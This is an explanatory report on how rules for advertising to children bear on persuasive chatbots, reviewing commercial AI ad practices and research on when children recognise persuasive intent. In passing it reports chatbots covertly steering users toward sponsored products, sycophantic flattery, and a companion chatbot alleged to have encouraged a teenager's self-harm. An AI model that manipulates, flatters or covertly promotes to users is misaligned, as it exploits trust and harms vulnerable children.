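# What restrictions on advertising to children imply for persuasive conversational AI

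## How does an AI that persuades in conversation differ from an advertisement?

Laws and industry rules limit how companies may advertise to children. Governments have adopted such restrictions for about fifty years, mainly because young children do not recognise that an advertisement aims to persuade them. Chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, now raise a related problem. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A chatbot can recommend a pair of shoes to a child and, a minute later, advise the same child on a quarrel with a friend.

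According to *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the US advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, 64 percent of American teenagers have used an AI chatbot and 30 percent use one daily. Use is higher among Black and Hispanic teenagers (roughly seven in ten) than among white teenagers (58 percent), and only about half of parents know that their teenagers use chatbots. These figures cover chatbots of every kind, from homework helpers to artificial friends. The data on younger children are patchier, but more than 800,000 children had profiles on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, when the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company in 2023.

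### The parts of an advertisement

A sponsor pays for a television commercial to promote a product, and a regulator can fine the sponsor or restrict the product. The commercial has a beginning and an end, and usually looks and sounds different from the programme around it, so a regulator can require a clear break before it. Everyone watching the channel sees the same thirty seconds, so a parent can see exactly what the child saw, and a regulator can do the same by reviewing a recording.

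A chatbot's reply may lack any of the usual features of an advertisement, such as a sponsor, a label, a shared audience or a product. Suppose a twelve-year-old asks which running shoes to buy, and the reply names a brand. The brand may have paid for the mention, or its name may have come up often in the text the model learned from. Nothing marks where help stops and promotion starts. Nobody else receives quite the same reply, because the program composed it from this child's question and possibly from what the child typed last week. If the child then asks whether to drop a friend, the answer may change what the child does without promoting a product.

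Kopp says conversational systems differ from earlier commercial media in three ways. They respond to the user's reactions as they happen, remember earlier sessions, and can adapt both the choice of product and the style of persuasion to the person. Memory is easy to confirm, since some companies describe it in their help pages. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot adapts its sales pitch to a particular child, because, as Kopp complains, nobody outside the companies can inspect the systems.

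### What a listener has to recognise

Researchers on children and advertising distinguish selling intent, the aim of getting someone to buy a product, from persuasive intent, the aim of changing what someone believes, wants or does by influencing their attitudes. Children generally grasp selling intent earlier. A child may know that a commercial is there to sell cereal without seeing that the cartoon character is there to make the cereal seem fun. The distinction matters more with chatbots than it did with television, because a child who has learned to check whether a message is selling something may correctly decide that a chatbot isn't, and still be persuaded by it.

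Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about how, why and by whom others try to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored this knowledge, and they set out how people acquire it and use it to cope. In their model the target of persuasion takes an active part, building up beliefs about persuaders over time and reading a message differently after spotting a tactic. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, give the example of a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. One reader assumes an oversight, while another, who knows why a business might leave a grade out, suspects a dirty kitchen. Spotting a tactic need not lead to resistance, and someone who decides that a seller is trying to help may become more receptive. But people can draw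 on their persuasion knowledge only once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, as *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* explains. The knowledge grows with age and with exposure to marketing, according to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, although even young children have the rudiments. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe the model's influence on consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields. Advertising literacy is a narrower term for the ability to recognise, understand and critically evaluate advertising.

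If people must recognize persuasion before they can guard against it, a medium that removes the cues for recognition should leave them less guarded. This is the main worry about chatbots, but some evidence points the other way. In three experiments, Gurney and colleagues compared how people reacted to information missing from an ordinary listing and from a conversation. Some of the conversations were with a restaurant host, some with the Google Assistant, and the last experiment concerned hiring a dog-walker. Participants thought less of a business that withheld information in conversation, and were more likely to remember that it had done so. People in a conversation seem to ask themselves why the other party left something out. It is less clear how far this helps with a chatbot that promotes a product, because a paid suggestion inside a useful answer doesn't leave a noticeable gap the way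 a refusal to answer does.

### When the chatbot feels like a friend

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a character, celebrity or other figure that feels like friendship. For example, a child can feel close to a television presenter who doesn't know the child exists. The bond is less obviously one-sided with a chatbot because it replies, and it may use the child's name or mention the child's bad day at school yesterday. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many sessions.

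*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) gives examples of AI companions, including Replika, a subscription app in which users create a personal digital friend, and XiaoIce, which has millions of users in Asia. People of all ages have downloaded such companions more than half a billion times worldwide. The same design has spread to apps that teenagers already have on their phones, such as Snapchat, which puts a chatbot called My AI in its users' contact lists.

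People can become attached to a conversational AI even when they know what it is. Figueroa retells a story from the 1960s about ELIZA, an early program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew that ELIZA was a program but still asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. This is a reason to doubt that a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" will do much against persuasion through relationship, meaning influence that works because the person trusts, likes or feels attached to the source.

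### Four cases, and who earns what

"Persuasive AI" covers several quite different arrangements, and a rule that fits one may miss another entirely. It helps to separate four of them.

| Case | Sponsor | Product | Boundary | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the chat | Outside advertiser | Yes | Visible | Varies with the conversation |
| Paid recommendation inside a reply | Outside advertiser | Yes | Faint or absent | Often one person |
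| Provider selling its own subscription, or more time in the app | The provider itself | The chatbot | Visible for a banner, absent for a friendly plea to stay | One person or many |
| Influence on beliefs or conduct with no sponsor | None | None | Absent | One person |

The first two rows together make up conversational advertising, which is paid promotion delivered inside or beside a chatbot's replies. Kopp surveyed nine companies in spring 2026 and judged that seven of them (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) were showing advertisements in AI chat, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or likely to be doing one or both. This is an advocate's reading, in a report that calls for a ban on all advertising directed at children, and the seven include companies judged only likely to be doing these things. Kopp also discloses using Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic,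 to help with research and drafting. Anthropic is one of the nine companies, and the only one Kopp credits with publicly committing to stay free of advertisements.

Labelled advertisements in a chatbot bring in money much as they do on a search engine. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear under a label below a reply, for users of the Free and Go plans. Advertisers bid for the space, and a system separate from the chat model picks the advertisement by weighing bids against relevance. By Kopp's account, the test passed $100 million in annualised revenue in about six weeks, and advertisers can now pay by views, clicks or results such as a purchase. These advertisements still have a sponsor, a product and a boundary separating them from other content, but they no longer have a common audience, because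 the choice of advertisement depends on the current conversation and, for users who leave personalisation on, may also draw on past chats and stored memories.

Snap's AI Sponsored Snaps also blur the boundary between advertisement and conversation. They are advertisers' own chatbots, and they appear among a user's chat threads. Kopp argues that a pale grey "Ad" tag is of little use on something that otherwise behaves like any other contact.

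**A paid recommendation** puts the promotion inside the answer, which makes it a form of embedded advertising, or advertising built into other content such as a game, a video or a conversation. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, includes sponsored products in its replies, and Amazon charges the seller for each click. On screens these products are labelled "Sponsored". Kopp reports that on speakers without a screen, an older Alexa feature suggests products after a conversation with no spoken disclosure of sponsorship. OpenAI rules out paid influence on ChatGPT's answers. The practice is a concern because most participants in the experiments of Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did not notice when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored books. Brands can also pay consultants to get them mentioned in chatbots' replies, a growing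 trade called generative engine optimisation, and the chatbot's provider need not receive any of that money.

A provider selling its own service needs no advertiser. Replika, for example, relies on subscriptions. ChatGPT users who turn off advertisements on the Free plan get fewer messages, and when they run out, they may see a banner offering an upgrade or the option to turn advertisements back on. Few people would mind such a banner, but the case is harder when the program selling the service is also a companion the user has come to love. Figueroa cites press reports of a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend.

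A company can earn more when users spend longer in its app, even if they buy nothing, because longer conversations create more places for advertisements and more information about the user. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows no advertisements inside its Meta AI chats, but since 16 December 2025 it has used those chats, both typed and spoken, to target advertising on its other services. It excludes sensitive topics such as religion and health, but according to Kopp, American users cannot opt out. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, though users cannot easily check this.

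**Influence with no sponsor** earns the provider nothing directly. A child asks whether a diet is safe, whether to tell a parent about something, or which side is right in a war, and acts on the reply. Nobody paid for that answer, and it may be hard to find anyone who intended its effect. The provider may still gain indirectly if agreeable answers bring users back, which is one reason to worry about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. The harm can be much worse than a wasted purchase. Figueroa discusses the case of a Florida teenager who took his own life after exchanges with a companion chatbot that, his mother alleged, had encouraged self-harm. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, so no court ruled on the merits.

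### What companies promise about under-18s

OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It identifies them using age information on the account and, where available, a prediction model based on signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the general topics of conversation. This is a type of age assurance, which means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, accounts that the model only predicts may belong to a minor are also not shown advertisements. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* is worded a little more loosely and says that teenagers do "not currently" see advertisements on any plan. Kopp notes that OpenAI's original commitment, in January 2026, applied only "during our test".

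The promise has gaps. A fifteen-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult will see advertisements. A child who uses ChatGPT without logging in may also see them, because OpenAI allows advertisements there and requires only that they suit all audiences.

Kopp found in June 2026 that other companies promised less. Microsoft shows no personalised advertisements to children's accounts in its Copilot chatbot, but other advertisements can still appear. Meta limits the targeting of users it recognises as under 18 to age and location, and keeps them out of the system that turns chats into advertising data. Amazon, Google, Snap and xAI disclosed no comparable protection specific to AI. An adult sets up Amazon's speaker, but anyone in the house can then talk to it. Amazon says it serves no interest-based advertisements to a child using a child profile, but has not explained what happens on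 a shared device when no such profile is active. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, and TikTok, the ninth company, limits the targeting of teenagers but has no standalone chatbot.

Nearly all of these commitments concern advertisements that somebody else has paid for. OpenAI describes ads as "paid placements", so its promise to keep them away from teenagers, as worded, does not stop the company from urging a teenager to buy ChatGPT Plus.

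## At what age do children recognise that a message is meant to persuade them?

By about five, most children can tell a television commercial from a programme, and by about eight most can say that commercials try to sell things. Far fewer can explain that an advertiser is trying to change what they think or want. In the studies that tested for this most strictly, most eleven- and twelve-year-olds could not explain it. Researchers have disputed all these ages since the 1970s, partly because they have used the same name for different abilities.

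### Telling an advertisement from a programme

Children under four or five tend to mistake a commercial for another scene in the programme it interrupts. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*. They found that children first tell commercials from programmes by surface cues, saying for example that commercials are shorter or funnier. ChangeLab Solutions' *Child development and interactive marketing* notes that children may rely on such superficial features alone, so telling the two apart doesn't show that they know what a commercial is for.

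Young children seem unreliable even at telling commercials from programmes. Kunkel (1984), in *Children's understanding of television advertising*, describes an experiment in which Palmer and McDowell stopped a tape of Saturday-morning programmes at set points and asked five- to seven-year-olds whether they had just seen part of the show or a commercial. The children identified commercials correctly about 64 percent of the time in one programme and 55 percent in the other, when guessing would have given about 50 percent. The networks' usual announcement before a break made no useful difference. Ballard-Campbell found much the same with boys of four, six and eight, who were right 55, 65 and 71 percent of the time. But even four-year-olds seem able to use a warning if it is explicit enough. When a voice told the boys that a commercial was coming, over a picture of a red stop sign, the scores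 rose to 76, 80 and 91 percent.

*Children and television advertising*, Bjurström's (1994) review for the Swedish Consumer Agency, put the age rather later. It concluded that some children can tell commercials from programmes at three or four, but that most learn to do so between six and eight, and practically all can by ten. Much of the disagreement comes from method. Researchers who watched for a change in children's attention when the commercials began reported early ages, but a three-year-old may look up because the music got louder and know nothing about commercials. Researchers who interviewed children reported later ages, and Bjurström trusted the interviews more.

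### From selling to persuading

A child can grasp selling intent by noticing that somebody wants people to buy a toy. Recognising persuasive intent is harder because, as ChangeLab Solutions explains, persuasion works by changing other people's mental states, typically by making them believe a product is desirable.

Psychologists connect the ability to recognise persuasion to theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Most children pass the simplest test of it at four or five, when they can predict that a boy will look for his chocolate where he left it, even though his mother moved it while he was away. They usually need a few more years to work out what one person wants another to believe. In 2005, the developmental psychologists Moses and Baldwin argued that research on children and advertising had made too little use of research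 on theory of mind. They also stressed that children need self-control to apply such knowledge when they see an appealing advertisement, so they may have the knowledge before they can use it.

Drawing on earlier experiments, Wilcox and colleagues say that children develop a coherent understanding of beliefs, desires and motives at age six or later. Children as young as three try to persuade parents and friends, but they use fewer and cruder methods than children a few years older. In a 1993 study by Aloise-Young, six-year-olds could not describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of being picked for a team. Gentner, using Sesame Street characters in a role-playing task, found that preschool children understood buying well before selling. Faber, Perloff and Hawkins found that skill at taking another person's role best predicted whether a child understood the persuasive intent of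 advertising.

Watching more commercials apparently does not speed up children's understanding much. Children who watch a lot of television do no better than others of the same age, as we would expect if understanding depends on this kind of development.

The best-known figures come from a 1974 study by Robertson and Rossiter, who interviewed 289 boys in the first, third and fifth grades, roughly six to eleven years old. They reported that 53 percent of first-graders understood persuasive intent, rising to 87 percent by third grade, at about age nine, and 99 percent by fifth grade. *Children's Susceptibility to Television Advertising* (Rossiter, 1974), a doctoral dissertation on what appears to be the same group of boys, shows that these figures combine two levels of understanding. Interviewers asked six open questions, such as why television shows commercials and what commercials try to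 get you to do, and three graduate students scored the answers. A boy reached the lower level if he mentioned only that he would go and buy something, and the higher level if he described what the seller was trying to do. Only 15 percent of first-graders, 24 percent of third-graders and 32 percent of fifth-graders reached the higher level.

Later interviews in Britain gave similarly low numbers. Oates, Blades and Gunter asked children aged six, eight and ten about the purpose of advertising. According to the Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from a British industry body, none of the six-year-olds mentioned persuasion, and only a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds did. *Children's understanding of television advertising* (Oates, Blades and colleagues, 2003) found the same pattern in group discussions.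 No six-year-old could explain the persuasive purpose of advertising, a minority of eight-year-olds could, and a fair number of ten-year-olds still could not.

Blades told a conference in 2001 that some six-year-olds thought commercials gave viewers a chance to get a drink or go to the toilet, while eight-year-olds thought commercials told people what was in the shops (Nursery World, *In brief...Young children and advertising*, 2001). Both answers are partly right, since viewers do use the breaks that way and commercials do carry information. *Exploring children's understanding of television advertising* reports that children see advertising as serving viewers and television channels as well as advertisers, and argues that researchers have concentrated too narrowly on the advertiser's purpose. This is a fair criticism of how researchers score answers, but a child who thinks of a commercial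 only as a service to viewers still has no reason to be wary of it.

Two more recent studies measured children's understanding of selling intent and persuasive intent separately. *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2010) used a computer-assisted survey of 294 children aged eight to twelve and 198 young adults, with the adults' actual knowledge as the benchmark. Most children recognised advertising as well as adults did by nine or ten. At twelve they still understood both intents less well than adults, and they came to understand selling intent first. *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising* (Carter, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian children between about four and twelve, then had them choose pictures and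 talk in small groups. Most could describe selling intent by seven or eight. At eleven or twelve, 90 percent could do so, but only 40 percent showed an awareness of persuasive intent.

Carter and colleagues' results suggest that, for several years, many children know that advertisements are meant to sell things but have little idea how they do it. The study was intended to challenge the common assumption that a child who can say "they want you to buy it" has what is needed to resist. Whether either kind of understanding protects a child is a separate question.

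### Knowing the tactics

The last ability in the sequence is understanding why advertisers use particular methods, such as hiring a footballer or repeating a slogan. Young children often take these methods at face value. Bjurström retells an experiment in which children aged four to seven watched Fred Flintstone and Barney Rubble promise that a chocolate cereal would make them smile. When asked why they wanted the cereal, three-fifths of the children said it would make them smile, and more than half said Fred and Barney liked it. In another study, a commercial that mixed shots of toy cars with film of a real motor race gave younger children an unrealistic idea of what the toys could do.

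Rossiter also scored whether the boys could describe how a commercial stages or distorts what it shows. Two percent of first-graders could, compared with 8 percent of third-graders and 22 percent of fifth-graders. One boy who could said of the commercials for G.I. Joe, a toy soldier, "They show a stream running through your backyard and that's kind of impossible." A larger share of the fifth-graders, 59 percent, had noticed that a product did not match its advertisement, often because they had bought it and it broke.

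Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg later studied this more systematically. They asked 34 advertisers of children's products what they hoped to achieve with each of six tactics (repetition, product demonstrations, appeals to popularity, humour, celebrities and free gifts), then asked 209 children the same question. Children's answers moved closer to the advertisers' between the ages of eight and twelve, with the clearest jump around ten. The age at which their answers matched adults' varied by tactic, which is unsurprising, since the purpose of a free toy in a cereal box is easier to recognise than that of a joke.

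### Why the estimates run from under five to over twelve

The wording of a question can greatly change how many children seem to understand that commercials are meant to sell. Kunkel cites a 1977 study in which Ward, Wackman and Wartella asked four- and five-year-olds several questions. When asked "What is a commercial?", 10 percent gave an answer that showed an understanding of selling. The figure was 22 percent for "What do commercials try to do?" and 62 percent for "What does this commercial for X want you to do?" If the same children answered all three questions, at least half of them must have shown this understanding on the last question but not on the first.

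Some researchers concluded that interviews were the wrong tool, since small children may know more than they can put into words. In 1980 Donohue, Henke and Donohue showed children aged three to six a cereal commercial and asked them which of two pictures showed what the commercial was meant to get them to do. One picture had a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other had a child watching television. About 80 percent chose the supermarket, and the researchers took this to mean that the children understood persuasive intent.

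That reading is generous, because children who guessed between two pictures would be right half the time, and a child could also pick the supermarket because the cereal was in it. In 1983, Ballard-Campbell tested boys with toy commercials and added a third picture, of a child playing with the toy. The boys had to choose the buying picture after each of two commercials. Only 13 percent of four-year-olds did so, barely more than the 11 percent expected from guessing, compared with 33 percent of six-year-olds and 80 percent of eight-year-olds. Macklin first obtained results like Donohue's but could not reproduce them in 1985, and Wilcox and colleagues list that among several failed attempts. Macklin later developed other non-verbal tests, and Bjurström cites that work among the studies in which some children, though not most, understood the purpose of commercials at about five.

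The three-picture task can also count a partly correct answer as wrong. A commercial is meant to make a child imagine playing with the toy, so a four-year-old who picks that picture has understood part of its purpose. Kunkel, who used a similar task with cereal, gave partial credit for the picture of a child eating it.

Both camps are probably partly right. Pictures reveal some understanding that young children cannot express, particularly at around seven. But all the picture tasks are about buying, so a child can answer them correctly without any idea of persuasion. Rossiter checked whether boys scored higher in the interviews simply because they were more articulate, and found that the link between grade and understanding hardly changed after allowing for parents' education. Parents' education is a rough proxy for how well a child talks, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

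Whether a child is judged to understand persuasive intent depends heavily on the test. The boy who told Rossiter's interviewers that commercials "make you buy toys or something like that" passed at the lower level, so he would have been counted in the 53, 87 or 99 percent. He failed at the higher level because he said nothing about what the seller was trying to do. He would very likely have passed Donohue's test by choosing the supermarket. If he had given the Sheffield researchers the same answer, they would probably have counted him among the children who did not mention persuasion.

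| What the child had to do | Age or school grade | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the buying picture from two (Donohue) | 3–6 | About 80% |
| Choose the buying picture from three, twice (Ballard-Campbell) | 4, 6, 8 | 13%, 33%, 80% |
| Say what one particular commercial wants you to do (Ward) | 4–5 | 62% |
| Say what a commercial is, in a way that shows its purpose (Ward) | 4–5 | 10% |
| Mention at least that commercials lead you to buy (Robertson and Rossiter) | Grades 1, 3, 5 | 53%, 87%, 99% |
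| Describe what the seller is trying to do (Rossiter) | Grades 1, 3, 5 | 15%, 24%, 32% |
| Explain the advertiser's financial interest (Ward) | 5–6, 8–9, 11–12 | 4%, 15%, 38% |

All the rows for Ward come from the same 1977 work. Depending on the question and the standard, that work can support the claim that most children understand advertising before they start school, or that most still do not understand it when they leave primary school.

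Reviewers have sometimes added to the confusion by pooling results. Martin combined 23 studies in 1997 and found a moderate correlation (0.37) between age and understanding of advertising's intent. Wilcox and colleagues object that the studies mixed understanding that an advertisement is meant to sell with the more demanding understanding that it is meant to persuade. Young had warned against mixing the two seven years before Martin's review.

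### How the APA reached eight and the Swedish agency twelve

The APA's task force, Wilcox and colleagues, followed the communication researcher Donald Roberts in defining a mature understanding of advertising. On this definition, a person knows that the source has different interests from the audience, that the source intends to persuade, that persuasive messages are biased, and that biased messages must be interpreted differently from unbiased ones. The task force argued from general psychology that children younger than seven or eight would struggle with this because they find it hard to take another person's point of view in abstract situations. It then reviewed the advertising studies, set aside the picture results as unreliable or too easy, and found that the rest agreed with the prediction. It concluded that most children under seven or eight do not recognise persuasive intent.

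The task force meant age eight, the usual shorthand for when children recognise persuasive intent, as a lower limit. In its view, children on average do not reach a mature understanding before seven or eight, and what they understand at that age is often rudimentary. A child may know that commercials are meant to sell things without realising that they are biased. The task force found far less research on when children learn to allow for bias, and asked for studies to find the upper end of the vulnerable age range.

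The evidence for age eight is good, but not as clear and compelling as the report calls it. Few of the studies tested all four parts of the definition, and the task force itself complained that many tested only whether a child knew that a commercial was meant to sell something. Just over half of Robertson and Rossiter's first-graders, most of whom would have been six or seven, met that easier standard. Eight may therefore be slightly late for many children if recognising selling intent is enough, but it is almost certainly too early if a child must understand persuasion. Kunkel, one of the report's main authors, had also run one of the failed replications of Donohue's picture test. That does not make the criticism wrong, but it means the task force included a party to the dispute.

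Bjurström used nearly the same literature and a nearly identical four-part definition, but differed on how much of the definition a child must master. Bjurström accepted that most children have a basic understanding of advertising's purpose by eight to ten, but gave more weight to what the review calls a fuller understanding, which includes the ability to explain the advertiser's financial interest. The main evidence was Ward's figures of 4 percent at ages five to six, 15 percent at eight to nine and 38 percent at eleven to twelve. Bjurström concluded from these and a few similar studies that a fuller understanding develops only after twelve.

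Those numbers show that most children did not recognise persuasive intent by the age of twelve. The data stop there, so the age at which most children do recognise it could be thirteen or sixteen. Bjurström also cautioned that most of the research was American and might not apply to Sweden, where children watched about half as much television as American children.

The Advertising Association says that Bjurström's research was instrumental in Sweden's decision to ban television advertising to children under twelve. This is doubtful, at least for the 1994 review, because its foreword, dated October 1994, describes the ban as already part of Swedish broadcasting law. The consumer board that wrote the foreword also said that research should not settle whether to allow advertising to children, which it called a question of ethics and of how a society sees children's needs. On that view, an age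 limit of twelve is a moral and political choice that research can inform. The same is true of a limit of eight, since no experiment can determine how much children should have to understand before advertisers may approach them directly.

### Games, web pages and video

Nearly all of these ages come from studies of television advertising, where a commercial has a start and an end and usually a jingle. Ali (2008), in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet*, notes that children can pick out television advertisements from as young as four. They do much worse on web pages. In experiments that Ali, Blades and colleagues published in 2009, 401 children in Britain and Indonesia looked at printed copies of invented web pages and pointed to whatever they thought was an advertisement. Six-year-olds found a quarter of the advertisements, eight-year-olds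 half, and ten- and twelve-year-olds about three-quarters, even though these were separate advertisements on a still page, with no game or story to distract from them.

Embedded advertising removes more of the cues that help children recognise an advertisement. An advergame is a game that a company builds around its brand, so a child who plays it is inside the advertisement from the start. *Comparing TV ads and advergames targeting children* reports that children's persuasion knowledge shaped how they responded to a television commercial, whereas their response to an advergame depended mainly on how much they liked the game. Adding advertising cues to the game weakened the effect of liking it but did not raise children's persuasion knowledge, which is the effect a regulator would expect from a label.

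Advertising is even harder to recognise from surface features in an online video where a presenter opens a toy that a company has supplied. The presenter, room and tone of voice may be the same as in last week's video, and there may be no break before the advertisement. A child who has learned to recognise commercials as the short, loud segments between programmes would have no such cues here, or in a chatbot's reply that contains a paid recommendation. For these formats, the ages found for television are better treated as the earliest at which recognition is likely, because a child who doesn't notice an advertisement can't consider its purpose.

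In their 2004 report for the APA's task force, Wilcox and colleagues described a game on Barbie's website in which a girl entered her tastes in clothes and activities and received a "suggestion" of which doll would make a good friend for her. They admitted that psychologists knew virtually nothing about how children recognise such messages.

There is evidence that young children understand notices better when the wording is simple. Fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade (roughly ages five to eight) understood "some assembly required" in a toy commercial. More than twice as many understood "you have to put it together".

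## Does recognising an advertisement protect a child from it?

Recognising an advertisement usually does not protect a child much, as far as researchers can tell. Children who know they are watching an advertisement and understand its purpose still tend to like the product more afterwards. This knowledge does seem to help some older children, especially those who have another reason to say no.

This is awkward for age-based rules, which roughly assume that a child who recognises an advertisement and understands its purpose becomes sceptical of it, and so is harder to persuade. On this reasoning, the law needs to protect children only until they can recognise persuasion, and after that companies may fairly advertise to them. According to *Changing the Rules of the Game*, a memo on digital marketing (Nairn, 2009), Coca-Cola and Cadbury used this reasoning to justify their own age limit of twelve.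 The same reasoning supports labels and school lessons about advertising, since anything that helps a child recognise an advertisement should help the child resist it.

For a long time, most researchers studied either what children understood about advertising or how it affected them, and seldom measured both in the same children, as Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) pointed out in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* In 1974, Robertson and Rossiter found that boys who understood the intent of commercials wanted the advertised products less. Age could explain this, because older boys understand more and may also have outgrown the advertised toys.

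### Are teenagers harder to influence?

In *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, Livingstone and Helsper (2006) compared research on children's understanding of advertising with research on how food advertising affects them. If understanding protected children, advertising should influence them less as they get older. Their review found that understanding improved with age, as expected, but found no matching decline in influence. Food advertising seemed to affect teenagers as well as young children, and Livingstone and Helsper concluded that the evidence did not support the common belief that it affects the youngest most.

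They explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo. In this model, people who think carefully about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who think little about it respond to cues such as a famous face or a catchy tune. Young children, who know little about advertising, would be susceptible to jingles and cartoon characters. Teenagers can follow and judge an argument, so an advertiser can persuade them with a good one. On this account, learning about advertising changes which advertisements work on a child, but does not necessarily make advertising less effective overall.

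The explanation is plausible, but Livingstone and Helsper proposed it after seeing the pattern, which came largely from comparing separate studies with different products and measures. Such comparisons could easily miss a modest decline in persuadability with age. Nairn quotes Chernin, who wrote in 2008 that nobody had conclusively shown younger children to be more persuadable. That is a weaker claim than saying children of all ages are equally persuadable.

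Newer experiments also contain exceptions. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, a systematic review by Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), describes one in which a commercial showed physical activity alongside a sugary cereal. It raised five- and six-year-olds' opinion of the cereal above that of ten- and eleven-year-olds. In another, children's preference for McDonald's after seeing it in a film fell steadily with age from nine to fifteen. No comparison group saw the film without the product, so fifteen-year-olds may like McDonald's less regardless of the film.

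### Measuring knowledge and influence together

Rozendaal and colleagues surveyed 296 Dutch children aged eight to twelve. They estimated each child's exposure to television advertising from how often the child watched six programmes with many commercials around them, and asked how often commercials made the child want toys, food, computer games and other products. Children who saw more advertising wanted the products more often, and exposure accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in desire. The link was about as strong among children who were good at recognising commercials, or who understood selling intent, as among the rest. Understanding persuasive intent weakened the link in children aged ten and over, but strengthened it in younger ones.

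On average, the children answered 5.5 of the six recognition questions correctly, so the survey included very few poor recognisers to compare with the others. The result for persuasive intent was the only significant one among several similar tests, so chance is a real possibility. The data are also correlational, so even a reliable pattern would not show that understanding caused the difference.

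Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles published since 2010, most of them about unhealthy food. They could pool nine studies that compared young people who saw an advertisement with others who saw none or one for something unrelated. Advertising improved attitudes to the brand or product by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), which means the average child who saw the advertising liked the product better than about 65 percent of the children who did not. The effect appeared both in children up to twelve and in teenagers.

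There were only nine studies, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. Thinking better of a snack also may not lead a child to eat it. *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, a 2025 systematic review, covers twelve randomised trials of television food advertising with children. Five reported a significant effect on what children preferred, chose or ate, and eight reported no significant effect on at least one such outcome.

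Only seven of the studies that Packer and colleagues reviewed tested whether understanding reduced the influence of advertising on attitudes. In five, it made no difference. The reviewers rated only one of the seven as having a low risk of bias. In that experiment, 98 Dutch teenagers played a pizza-making game with a familiar logo, an unfamiliar one or none. Players who recognised the commercial intent liked the brands as much as players who did not. But the game had not improved players' opinions of the brands, so there was no effect for recognition to reduce. The review's conclusion that understanding "does not protect" children is therefore stronger than its evidence supports. A safer conclusion is that researchers have looked for protection several times and seldom found it.

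### Persuasion without a conscious judgement

One possible reason is that advertising can work without the viewer judging it. In *Who's messing with my mind?*, Nairn and Fine (2008) applied dual-process models to advertising aimed at children. These models separate explicit thinking, which is deliberate and takes effort, from implicit processes, which are automatic and hard to control. Repeatedly pairing a product with something pleasant can make the product itself feel pleasant, which Nairn and Fine called implicit persuasion.

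In an example from Nairn, a child can warm to a yogurt because Shrek, the film ogre, is on the pot, even if the child knows exactly why he is there. The picture reminds the child of the film and perhaps of going to the cinema with friends. In an experiment by Gibson that Nairn cites, pairing the Coke and Pepsi logos with pleasant or unpleasant pictures and words changed the automatic reactions of people who had no strong preference for either brand. In another experiment, announcements warning against marijuana made people's automatic reactions to the drug more negative without changing the opinions they stated.

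Nairn thought digital marketing especially likely to work in this way because it is hard to recognise, it pairs the product with a reward such as winning, and a child can repeat the experience without limit. Nairn also argued that teenagers might resist less well than ten-year-olds, because the brain's response to rewards strengthens at puberty while self-control matures more slowly. Nairn inferred this from brain research and acknowledged that nobody had yet tested how well children of different ages could override implicit persuasion. Adults can do so to some extent if they are alert and have reason to suspect it.

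Tests of whether hidden advertising persuades children more than commercials do have given mixed results. Packer and colleagues found that children understood digital advertising less well than television commercials, yet the two changed children's attitudes by almost the same amount (0.35 and 0.36 standard deviations). One experiment in their review compared the formats directly in 940 children aged six to fourteen. Children who played a Coco Pops game liked the brand more afterwards than those who saw a Coco Pops commercial, and were less aware of the attempt to persuade them. But the game lasted ten minutes and the commercial 19 seconds, so the difference may have come from the longer exposure.

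In *Whose minds are messed up?*, Ambler soon objected to Nairn and Fine's paper, reading it as an accusation that advertisers deliberately manipulate young children's minds and questioning whether the case was credible. Nairn and Fine replied in *Not seeing the wood for the imaginary trees*, restating their objection that people often treat a child's scepticism about marketing as evidence that the child is a fair target. This is the point that matters most for regulation, and it holds even if advertisers have no wish to manipulate anyone. In a commentary on the exchange, *Debating children's susceptibility to persuasion*, Livingstone (2009) noted how little anyone knew about children's scepticism towards viral marketing and promotion on social networks.

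### Having knowledge and using it

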